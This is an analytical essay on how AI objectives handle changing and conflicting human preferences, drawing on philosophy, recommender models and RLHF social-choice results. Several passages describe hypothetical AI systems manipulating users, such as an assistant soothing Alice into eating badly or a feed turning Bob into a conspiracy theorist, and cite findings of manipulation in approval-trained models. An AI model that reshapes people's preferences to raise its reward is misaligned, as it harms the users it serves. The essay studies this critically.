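Adding the person's state of mind, θ, to the reward function does not settle which preferences to optimize, though one objection is that leaving it out causes the problem. A single fixed function R(s, θ, a) can cover all of Bob's states of mind and restore the missing time and frame of mind to the reward model. But it only records the undisputed fact that natural Bob dislikes the material and influenced Bob likes it. To add up the reward over a run, the system still needs a rule for which θ to enter at each step. If it enters the current one, it maximizes real-time reward and makes Bob a conspiracy theorist.

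Carroll and colleagues also prove that once the designer has chosen any of the reward-based rules, or any other way of scoring a complete run, an ordinary MDP can express it with a fixed reward. The construction stores the whole history in the state and gives the full score as reward at the end. This result favours the defenders of a fixed objective, because it shows that a fixed function is expressive enough to handle changing preferences. The developer still has to decide what the function should contain, and people's choices alone do not determine that.

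The cases of Bob and Diana are a further reason to doubt that a formula could determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues describe the two cases as mathematically identical, with the same pattern of states, actions and scores. Yet many people would side with natural Bob over influenced Bob, and with energetic Diana over tired Diana. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, so those people would think it gets at least one of them wrong.

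One could reply that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as that the trainer is honest and the conspiracy theories are false. I think this is correct, and Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could collect all the relevant facts and turn them into scores. Their model also gives people no direct way to score a change in themselves. Diana can rate nudges, but she cannot separately report that she would like to become someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and letting people rate such changes might distinguish some of the cases that now look the same.

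A sceptic may also object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score the first exposure at −10,000, which would remove the incentive to influence him in any run of up to a hundred steps. Carroll and colleagues answer that he would then be adjusting his score to outweigh influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could raise his own score in response, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. But natural Bob might honestly give −10,000, because that one exposure would take away years of the life he wants to live. The better answer is that people giving feedback rate what is in front of them, so a developer cannot be sure that their ratings include the value of everything that follows.

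It is less clear what counts as the baseline of "doing nothing". A personal trainer can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because it is roughly what a site would show if it ranked posts by users' votes, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were instead a feed full of outrage, a calmer feed would count as influencing its readers. For a chatbot, the baseline might be asking a friend or using another company's chatbot. The definition of influence depends on this choice, and so do three of the eight objectives: natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution where the baseline is hard to define, but being cautious means staying close to a baseline, so the advice doesn't help a developer choose one.

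Bob, Derek and Diana are invented examples, which can prove that an objective sometimes fails, and Carroll and colleagues claim no more than this for them. They cannot show how often a trained system would find a way to increase its reward by changing someone, or how large the change would be. In a talk later the same year, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described harmful behaviour that appeared, though only very rarely, after he and his collaborators trained a safety-trained model to win users' approval. An advantage of invented cases over data is that the developer can be assumed to know every reward function the person could have and exactly how each action would change them. The disagreement between the selves remains even then, so better measurement alone would not remove it.

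### Sharing the decision among past and future selves

Philosophers were debating how to choose for a changing person long before chatbots existed. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, connected the question to personal identity. If being the same person over time is a matter of degree, we can speak of earlier and later selves that are more weakly connected. He imagines a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the nobleman signs a document giving the land away, which can be cancelled only with his wife's consent, and asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. When he asks her for consent in middle age, she may feel that she owes her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it.

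Alice's first request resembles the nobleman's, so on this view her assistant has a reason to refuse the burger. But the same reasoning applies to unwise promises. If Bob, once influenced, made his assistant promise to keep supplying conspiracy theories even if he begged it to stop, the assistant would have the same sort of reason to continue.

A less one-sided approach gives every self a share in the decision. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes wondering whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour having adopted. He proposes choosing by a weighted average of what his past, present and future selves value. This resembles Harsanyi's sum, with the members of society replaced by the stages of one life.

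For Bob, let w be natural Bob's share of the weight. Each exposure is then worth

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

so showing him the material is worthwhile whenever natural Bob has less than half the weight. Everything depends on w, and the appeal to a collective does not fix it. It might seem fair to weight each self by how long it lasts. Over ten steps of constant exposure, influenced Bob is present for nine, so he gets 90% of the weight and each exposure is worth +80. The system has then won the vote by creating the voters. Setting the weights in advance prevents this, but somebody has to defend the numbers, and also the assumption that both Bobs' scores are on the same scale.

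Pettigrew has applied his approach to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is to ask the person who received it. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it led them into an experience that changed their values. Final reward has the same fault as this test. Pettigrew replaces the later self's verdict with the weighted average, which limits the later self's power but makes the choice of weights more important.

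Paul's own work raises a doubt about whether we can know enough about our future selves to weigh them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) asks the reader to imagine an offer to become a vampire. All your vampire friends recommend it, but they also tell you that only a vampire can understand what it is like. You can't tell whether they have discovered something wonderful or whether becoming vampires has distorted what they want. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could only learn by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about most. A transformative experience is both, and she argues that having a first child can be one. People then can't decide by comparing what their lives would be like with and without a child, because they don't know what parenthood would be like for them or how it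 would change them.

One natural objection is that decision theory can handle this like any other uncertainty. A woman might put a 70% chance on welcoming parenthood, worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance on regretting it, worth −15. The expected value is 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, so she should have the child. An assistant with records of thousands of parents might estimate those chances better than she could. Paul replies that you can know the likely amounts of joy and stress without knowing what the experience will be like, and that experts shouldn't make the decision for you, since you are the one who will be responsible for it.

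Her reply is persuasive against an assistant that takes over the decision, but weaker against one that only reports the estimates, because people have to choose somehow and statistics about others are better than nothing. The calculation is still incomplete, because the 10 and the −15 come from two different future women, neither of whom is making the decision. Combining them in one sum requires the common scale that Pettigrew's average also assumes.

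Paul's central cases involve a recognisable decision, but people can also change without making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love. Smiling at someone new or having coffee with them does not transform you, but a series of such steps can. Alice's assistant soothes one worry at a time, so there may be no single point at which it could have asked her whether she wanted to become the later Alice.

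## The view that systems should serve the preferences people endorse

People's desires can conflict even when they don't change over time. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of conflict central to his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He calls a desire for a thing, such as a cigarette, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. A person who wants a particular desire to move them to act has what he calls a second-order volition.

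Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Frankfurt's comparison of two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but the craving is too strong. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no desires about the craving and is indifferent to being an addict. The wanton may both want the drug and want to avoid it, but has no preference about which desire prompts action. Both addicts take the drug, so someone who knew only what they bought and used could not tell them apart.

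A system that learns from behaviour is in the same position as that observer. Some critics conclude that AI systems should serve people's desired preferences, the ones they endorse on reflection, even when their choices conflict with these preferences. The difficulty is finding out what people's desired preferences are.

### What a click leaves out

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's distinction to recommender systems, which decide what posts or videos a person sees next. Suppose someone scrolls past video x and stays on video y for twelve seconds. They may enjoy videos like y and want more of them. They may have stopped only because y was eye-catching, and have no preference between the two. They may think y was a waste of time and wish they had seen x, or think both were a waste and want something else. They may have been hate-watching. Or their spouse may have started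 talking to them, and they did not watch y at all.

The platform's record shows twelve seconds in all six cases, so a recommender that uses only this record will recommend more videos like y. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions. Someone who sees a smoker light up does not know whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feels ashamed of buying another pack.

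Real platforms rank posts by more than viewing time. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula that adds the probability of a like, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time. It then subtracts 10 times the probability that the post is clickbait, with smaller deductions for fake accounts and low-quality news. The deductions show that companies do not rank purely by engagement, meaning how much people use and respond to what they see. But the company defines what counts as clickbait, and the formula has no term for whether the viewer would rather have stopped.

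Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design. That is a fair criticism of clicks and viewing time, but some behaviour reveals something about second-order desires. Someone who sets a daily limit on an app, or deletes it, is acting on a view about their own habits. Such acts are rare compared with the thousands of clicks a platform records, and they seldom show which videos the person objected to.

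### How longer sessions can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their model user has two decision-makers, system 1 and system 2. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

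The user sees one item after another. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Staying for an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but staying for each one still means giving up W.

System 2 can't always leave at that point. Each item has probability p of appealing to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. System 2 decides whether to stop only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, by analogy with potato chips.

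A visit therefore has two parts. In the first, system 2 is interested, and this lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second expression is negative, system 2 never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

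If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, System 2 stays interested for ten items on average and gains 1 from each. The company then tries increasingly moreish content that is no more valuable.

| Chance that an item appeals to system 1 (p) | Average items per session | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the fourth, use almost doubles while the user loses nine-tenths of the benefit. In the last row, a visit would last 29 items and leave the user 9 worse off, so the user stays away. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly quit. The explanation depends on system 2 correctly predicting the value of a visit. A user who underestimated the pull of the app would keep coming back even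 though the visits left them worse off.

The company observes session length but not utility. If its content had instead held system 2's interest for 19 items, with p at zero, sessions would still have averaged 19 items, but the user would have gained 19 instead of 1. The company cannot tell the two cases apart using session length alone, even if it cares only about its users' welfare, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout. A well-meaning volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed by the user's clicks would have the same problem.

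Engagement can still be a good guide to utility. When system 1 plays no part (p is zero), use and utility rise together if the company makes its content more valuable or interesting for longer, as long as improving one doesn't worsen the other. Without that last condition, a company could increase use but lower utility by replacing a few excellent items with many mediocre ones. Five items worth 3 each give a net utility of 10, while ten items worth 1.5 each give 5, although the session is twice as long.

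Moreish content can also be good for people. Suppose that whatever raises p also makes each item more enjoyable on reflection, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Utility rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to 9.2 at p = 0.8 and 4.6 at p = 0.9. Up to p = 0.5, a company that maximised session length would be helping its users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such differences in content to the difference between salad and chips. A party host can safely refill the salad bowl whenever it is empty.

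Neither system's tastes change in this model. The company does harm only because it mistakes one part of the person for the whole, so collecting fresh data every week would not help. It needs a different kind of data, such as users' answers about whether their time was well spent. Audits of engagement ranking have since begun to collect such answers.

### Constraints on how preferences may develop

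Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person has two systems with settled preferences. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, instead describes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and abstract values such as security or achievement. All four can change, and using an AI system is one of the things that changes them.

Kanwal and Tran's system tries to increase a person's well-being over a whole history τ, which includes what happens in the world, how the person's preferences θ and beliefs develop, and what the system does. Because it has only an estimate of well-being, it must also obey several constraints on how it may affect the person. One of these concerns endorsement:

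J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here θ_T is the person's preference state at the final time T. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back from that state, and it is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. The designer sets a tolerance, and the system may not follow a policy whose D_refl exceeds it. D_refl is low for a piano student who hated practising but is glad of it at the end of the year, and high for someone who looks back on a year of late-night scrolling and wishes they had slept.

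But the system can influence θ_T. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice's assistant soothes her until she is satisfied with eating badly, so D_refl would be zero. The term therefore has the same weakness as their final-reward objective.

Two of the other constraints don't help Alice much. Kanwal and Tran limit how far a person's layers of preference may conflict. Alice's layers conflict at first, because she wants a burger but also values her health. If the assistant wears down that value until she no longer cares about her health, the conflict disappears, and the assistant scores better than if it had supported the value. Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would stop the assistant from telling Alice that burgers are harmless, but the assistant could still soothe her without saying anything false.

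Most of the protection therefore has to come from a separate bound on influence. Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention, and measure the gap between the preferences the person can be expected to have under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The function d is some measure of distance. The gaps may not add up to more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ_max.

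Suppose we could measure how much Alice cares about her diet on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the assistant, her score would stay at 8. With it, her score drops by half a point a week, reaching 3 after ten weeks. The weekly gaps between the two scores are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 5, and they add up to 27.5. A budget of 20 would rule out the assistant, but a budget of 30 would allow it.

The same budget would rule out a diet coach whose client begins at 3, asks for help, and reaches 8 after ten weeks, because those gaps also add up to 27.5. The bound limits how much a system changes someone, whatever the direction. Kanwal and Tran reply in part by letting the baseline vary. In education, for instance, they suggest comparing a software tutor with a human one, which would allow the software to change its pupils as much as a good teacher does. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is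 not enough when a person is already on a harmful course such as addiction.

The formula has two further problems. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the total gap accumulated by time t, so even a slow change eventually exceeds the limit. The formula also compares averages. If a person would have stayed at 5, and the system is equally likely to push them to 0 or 10, the expected value remains 5 and the measured influence is zero. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the probabilities of every possible course of development, this would count as influence.

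These faults can be repaired, and Kanwal and Tran offer the formulas as a starting point, leaving the distances, budgets and baselines open. They also suggest measuring endorsement over time instead of only at the end, which would let the early Alice object. But the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give her objection against the later Alice's approval, a question Pettigrew's average also leaves open.

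### Who decides what a person endorses

A company that withholds what people click on and offers what it considers better may seem to treat adults like children. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this objection in a fictional meeting at a technology company called Gamaface. Randy, its information architect, argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the company should supply cat videos, and that nobody in the room is entitled to decide otherwise. The company's ethicist replies that some of these people wish they read more poetry, and Randy answers that those people will have to live with failing their own ideals.

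The company has to put something at the top of the feed, and neither clicks nor stated wishes are a neutral basis for choosing it. Ranking by clicks favours people's impulses over what they want on reflection. Harald, the user researcher in the dialogue, suggests helping people reflect on what they want and then letting them set their own nudges. If a woman asks for poetry before cat videos on weekday evenings, a system that complies is following her choice, not imposing someone else's idea of a good life. She should also be able to change her mind. One compromise is to let her cancel the rule whenever she likes but have the cancellation take effect the next morning, so that she can't drop the rule on impulse when she is tired but isn't bound by an old resolution.

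The charge of paternalism is much stronger when developers infer what people endorse without asking them. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that people may judge an addict's desire for heroin to be no part of the addict's true self because they themselves disapprove of heroin. To study second-order desires on their own, it proposes cases where observers have no such opinion, such as that of Sandra, a student who is drawn to one subject but concludes on reflection that she should concentrate on another. A developer who thinks poetry is better than cat videos could easily let that opinion distort their judgment of what users endorse. Plenty of people watch cat videos after work, are glad they did, and would keep the habit on reflection.

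Asking people which preferences they endorse has limits. Brown reports that many users ignore the controls that platforms already offer. The ethicist at Gamaface observes that asking about regret is also imperfect, because someone who regrets the life they led might have regretted the alternative even more.

People may also have more than one considered view. A nurse planning her week on Sunday might decide to spend her evenings studying. On holiday, rested and thinking just as carefully, she might decide that she works too hard and should watch more television. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether a system should use a person's most recent answer or an average over the last day, week or year, and they know of no agreed rule.

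Philosophers have raised a similar problem about Frankfurt's hierarchy. If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one, the second-order desire might seem to need backing from a third, and so on. Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment could end the series. The philosopher Piper objects that a desire does not gain authority just because a person runs out of stamina or interest and stops there. Scanlon mentions that a desire might instead belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires. On this account, ten years of night classes would count in favour of the nurse's wish to study, but thirty years of smoking could also count in favour of a smoker's desire for cigarettes, since the habit plays a large role in their life too.

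A system can be useful without resolving all this. If a smoker consistently wants to quit when they think about it, the system can act on that. When the nurse's considered views disagree, it can ask her which one applies this month. Relying on what people endorse therefore gives clear guidance in some cases and none in others, but that is still more guidance than clicks provide.

The preferences people endorse on reflection can also be a worse guide than those learned from their behaviour. Someone whose family taught them to be ashamed of their sexuality may sincerely want to be rid of a desire that they would be happier accepting. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If those services had supplied only what she requested,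 she would probably not have seen these recommendations. Brown sees a tension here between giving people control and helping them understand themselves. As one remedy, Brown suggests that the recommender tell users what pattern it has found and ask whether they want more of the same. This would also reduce the risk of false conclusions, since a user may be getting such recommendations only because of the neighbourhood they live in.

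### Preferences nobody can observe

If people's actual reflections are patchy or mistaken, a designer might aim at what they would want under better conditions. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which concerns a future AI powerful enough to act for humanity as a whole. According to the reference entry of the same name on LessWrong, an online forum, the AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. It would then act on the desires that converge.

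The entry explains the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, while giving him box B would serve what Yudkowsky calls his volition, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

Fred's case is easy because anyone can open the box and ask him, but the rest of the formula can't be checked this way. One adviser may predict that a wiser Fred would be devout, and another that he would have lost his faith. There is no wiser Fred to ask, and developers have no examples of his choices to train a system on. They would also have to decide what wisdom is before they could extrapolate towards it. The forum's entry itself lists great difficulty first among the proposal's main problems.

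Yudkowsky presented his idea as a description of the objective, and an objective can be right even if nobody knows how to measure it. But developers must train a system on something they can measure. Nobody could disprove a claim about what someone would want if they were wiser, and such a claim could also justify overriding almost anything they say. This makes the charge of paternalism more serious than in the case of a woman who sets her own limits.

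A more modest version of this view can be tested. A system can predict what Fred will choose after he learns one fact, tell him the fact, and check whether the prediction was right. This serves his informed preferences one step at a time. It covers only preferences he can confirm for himself, and leaves out those of the person he wishes he were.

### Preferences that form during the asking

Most of these remedies involve asking people what they want, but their answers can depend on how they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews classic experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when told its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. People's expressed preferences also vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Many psychologists conclude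 that people often construct a preference on the spot. If so, a person may have no desired preference about something until a question leads them to form one.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents should help with this. They imagine a novice buying hiking boots. An agent can ask about size and price, but asking about lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, is no use if the buyer has never heard of it. The paper distinguishes between features people can answer questions about directly, features they can judge only after seeing examples, and features they need explained.

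In a test of this idea, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated shoppers for up to five turns, then recommend five items, from which the shopper picks one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, shoppers picked the right item 94.3% of the time when the model received their full preferences in advance. This fell to 27.6% when it had to help them work out their preferences. None of the five models tested got above 56% for clothes, films or books, and none volunteered explanations of technical features, though newer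 models may do better.

The scoring relies on fixed preferences. Each simulated shopper has a hidden target item that the conversation cannot change, and the shopper's preference on any feature matches that item. The shopper is therefore discovering an existing preference, much like the person trying out desk layouts in Chan and colleagues' work. The benchmark has no equivalent of an agent talking a real buyer into wanting different boots. The sweater study has a similar gap, because it counted a preference as formed when the participant wrote one down, and other examples might have led the same person to write something else.

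In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 participants to describe their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover and the sort of posts they liked, while the others revised their descriptions with only written instructions. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier one, and 23% were neutral. The others were about evenly split. So the interview helped, unlike the instructions alone, but it may also have influenced the standards by which people judged the feeds.

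A developer could test for such steering by randomly varying the help the system gives. If buyers end up wanting whichever boots they see first, wide or narrow, the order of the examples is producing the preference. This may hardly matter for boots or sweaters, but it matters far more for an assistant that people consult about their careers or marriages. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements on a system should grow with its influence.

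## The view that a single objective erases disagreement

Even if everyone endorsed their own preferences on reflection and never changed them, people would still disagree with one another. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's choices would have to reduce that disagreement to a single score for each answer. Pluralists, who want AI systems to reflect differing values, object that this can nearly erase minority preferences.

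A single objective can erase disagreement in two ways. *Sharpening* turns a modest majority among people into near-certainty in the model's answers. *Lost intensity* occurs because people's picks show which answer they prefer but little about how much they care, so a majority with a mild preference can outweigh a minority with far more at stake. A developer who removes the sharpening can still lose the information about intensity.

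For example, suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe without mentioning their diet. Recipe A contains meat and recipe B is vegetarian. Of the people who compare the two, 60% pick A and 40% pick B.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Sharpening follows from the two formulas behind RLHF. If p is the share of picks that go to A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Training multiplies each recipe's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, so the new odds are

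odds of A = starting odds × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β] = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model gave both recipes equally often, the starting odds are 1. The meat recipe gets 60% of the picks, which is odds of 1.5, so with β = 1 the trained model also gives it 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the trained model gives the meat recipe about 98% of the time.

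Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for two answers. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. Even a 51% majority, which a slightly different group of labelers might reverse, becomes 98% at β = 0.01.

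*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the penalty, a model would always give an answer that 51% of labelers prefer. The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the model towards its starting point, which may be nothing like people's preferences.

If the starting model gave the meat recipe 99 times in 100, the trained model gives it 99.3% of the time even with β = 1, although 40% of people want the other one. If the starting model gave it once in 100, the trained model gives it only 1.5% of the time, although most people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias *preference collapse*. It occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting more picks doesn't prevent it. Stopping the training early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because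 the objective itself has the wrong target.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real starting models are by drawing pairs of answers from two small, older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most pairs, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be a cause. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the small pieces of text it is built from, so a longer answer is usually far less probable. This makes the finding weaker evidence that opinions disappear, because a model can express the same opinion in many different wordings. It may have a tiny chance of producing one particular 200-word case for vegetarian cooking and still recommend vegetarian food often.

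Sharpening can also make a model worse at solving problems. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to a hard geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. If every attempt with coordinates succeeds, a model that uses them 40% of the time will almost certainly solve the problem within ten attempts. After sharpening at β = 0.1, it uses them about 2% of the time, and its chance of success within ten attempts falls to about 16%.

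### How much people care

The calculation so far treats every pick as equally important. Now suppose the 60% who like meat would happily eat either dinner, and value recipe A over B by 3 units. The other 40% don't eat meat, and value B over A by 10 units. Set the value of each group's less preferred recipe to 0. If each person picks according to a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, a meat eater picks A about 95.3% of the time and a vegetarian almost never does:

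share of picks for A = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.57

About 57% of the pooled picks are therefore for A, and the fitted gap is about 0.29. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both recipes equally often, the trained model gives the meat recipe about 95% of the time.

Averaged over everybody, the meat recipe is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the vegetarian one is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The trained model averages about 1.9, less than half of what it would average by always giving the vegetarian recipe. It gives the wrong recipe nearly every time, judged by the equally weighted sum that Harsanyi defended. Raising β to 1 would remove the sharpening, and the model would then give the meat recipe 57% of the time. The average would rise to only 2.7, because the meat recipe would still score higher.

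The intensity disappears because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone with a utility gap of 3 already picks their favourite 95% of the time, and a gap of 10 raises that only to nearly 100%. The vegetarians care more than three times as much, but their picks are only slightly more consistent.

More picks would not help. In another city, everybody might have the same mild preference for the meat recipe, with a gap of 0.29. Their picks would also split 57:43, but the meat recipe would be better for everyone. A developer who sees only the split can't tell which city it came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that turns pairwise picks into scores can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited data. As Halpern and colleagues explain, an even split may also come from people who don't care either way or from two halves of a population with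 strong, opposite preferences, and the fitted gap is zero in both cases.

Developers should not necessarily give more weight to whoever cares most. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a developer asked people how much they cared, the meat eaters could also claim a gap of 10, or of 50. Elections count every vote equally, however strongly the voter feels, and many people consider that a merit.

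### The voting rule inside the reward model

With only two answers, the one picked more often gets the higher score. With three or more, the pooled scores can rank an answer first even though most people prefer a different one. This can happen because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins a comparison with the other answers in the pool.

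Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over that answer's comparisons, must equal its actual win rate. Otherwise, the developer could improve the fit by slightly changing that answer's score. Since an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, the answer with the highest actual win rate must have the highest score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

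Suppose there is also a recipe C, which is recipe B in clumsier wording. The 60% who like meat rank the recipes A, B, C, and the 40% who don't eat meat rank them B, C, A. Suppose also that everyone always picks the recipe they rank higher and that the developer shows each pair equally often.

| Recipe | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (meat) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
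| B (vegetarian) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (B, worded clumsily) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Recipe B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each recipe equally often, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. Without C in the data, it gives A about 98% of the time, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody prefers C to B.

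A is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats every other answer head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda can fail to choose the Condorcet winner and that RLHF inherits this fault. It isn't obviously a fault here, because the vegetarian recipe is also better on average if the vegetarians care as much as we supposed. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. RLHF therefore doesn't always side with the majority.

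But the minority won here only because of a clumsy duplicate, which doesn't justify the result. Near-duplicates are common in practice. Developers sample candidate answers from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such a model tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of times each answer is repeated can then affect which view scores highest.

The meat eaters could also get their way by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, recipe B's average win rate would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would come first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF. Labelers paid for each comparison have little reason to lie, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's answers might do so.

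Many prominent projects reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, according to Halpern and colleagues. The resulting scores rank answers by how many of these votes they win, which is called the *Copeland rule*. Recipe A would then come first whether or not C was in the data. But the developer has recorded a 60:40 split as unanimous, so the reward model's training data no longer contain the disagreement.

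Pooling can also work well. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank answers by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise to each answer's value, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Labelers who sometimes misjudge a recipe's appeal would roughly meet this condition if they did so equally for all recipes, but a vegetarian's objection would not, because it applies only to recipes with meat.

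The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models score all answers with shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model with this restriction can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on the right one. The comparison with voting also has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect data.

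### How large the loss can be

In the recipe example, the best average utility was 4 and the trained model delivered 1.9, a ratio of about 2.1. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study a method's distortion, which is the largest value this ratio can take for any population. A method with a distortion of 1 always delivers the best achievable average.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and picks between answers by a Bradley–Terry model. The model multiplies the utility gap by a factor k, which is larger for people who pick more consistently. They call this factor β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The recipe example fits their model if we divide all the utilities by 10 and set k = 10. They also assume that the developer has picks from an unlimited number of people, doesn't know which utilities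 belong to whom, and can give the model any probabilities that the KL limit allows over a fixed set of answers.

Some loss is then unavoidable. In one example, k = 10 and there are a hundred possible answers. Just under 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With the right group sizes, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and the picks split 50:50 between every pair of answers. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but if each person supplies only one pick, it can be identified from the pooled picks only by guessing.

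The bounds below are approximations for large k. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because it reaches the same optimum in this model.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about k and about k²/4 | At least exponential in k |
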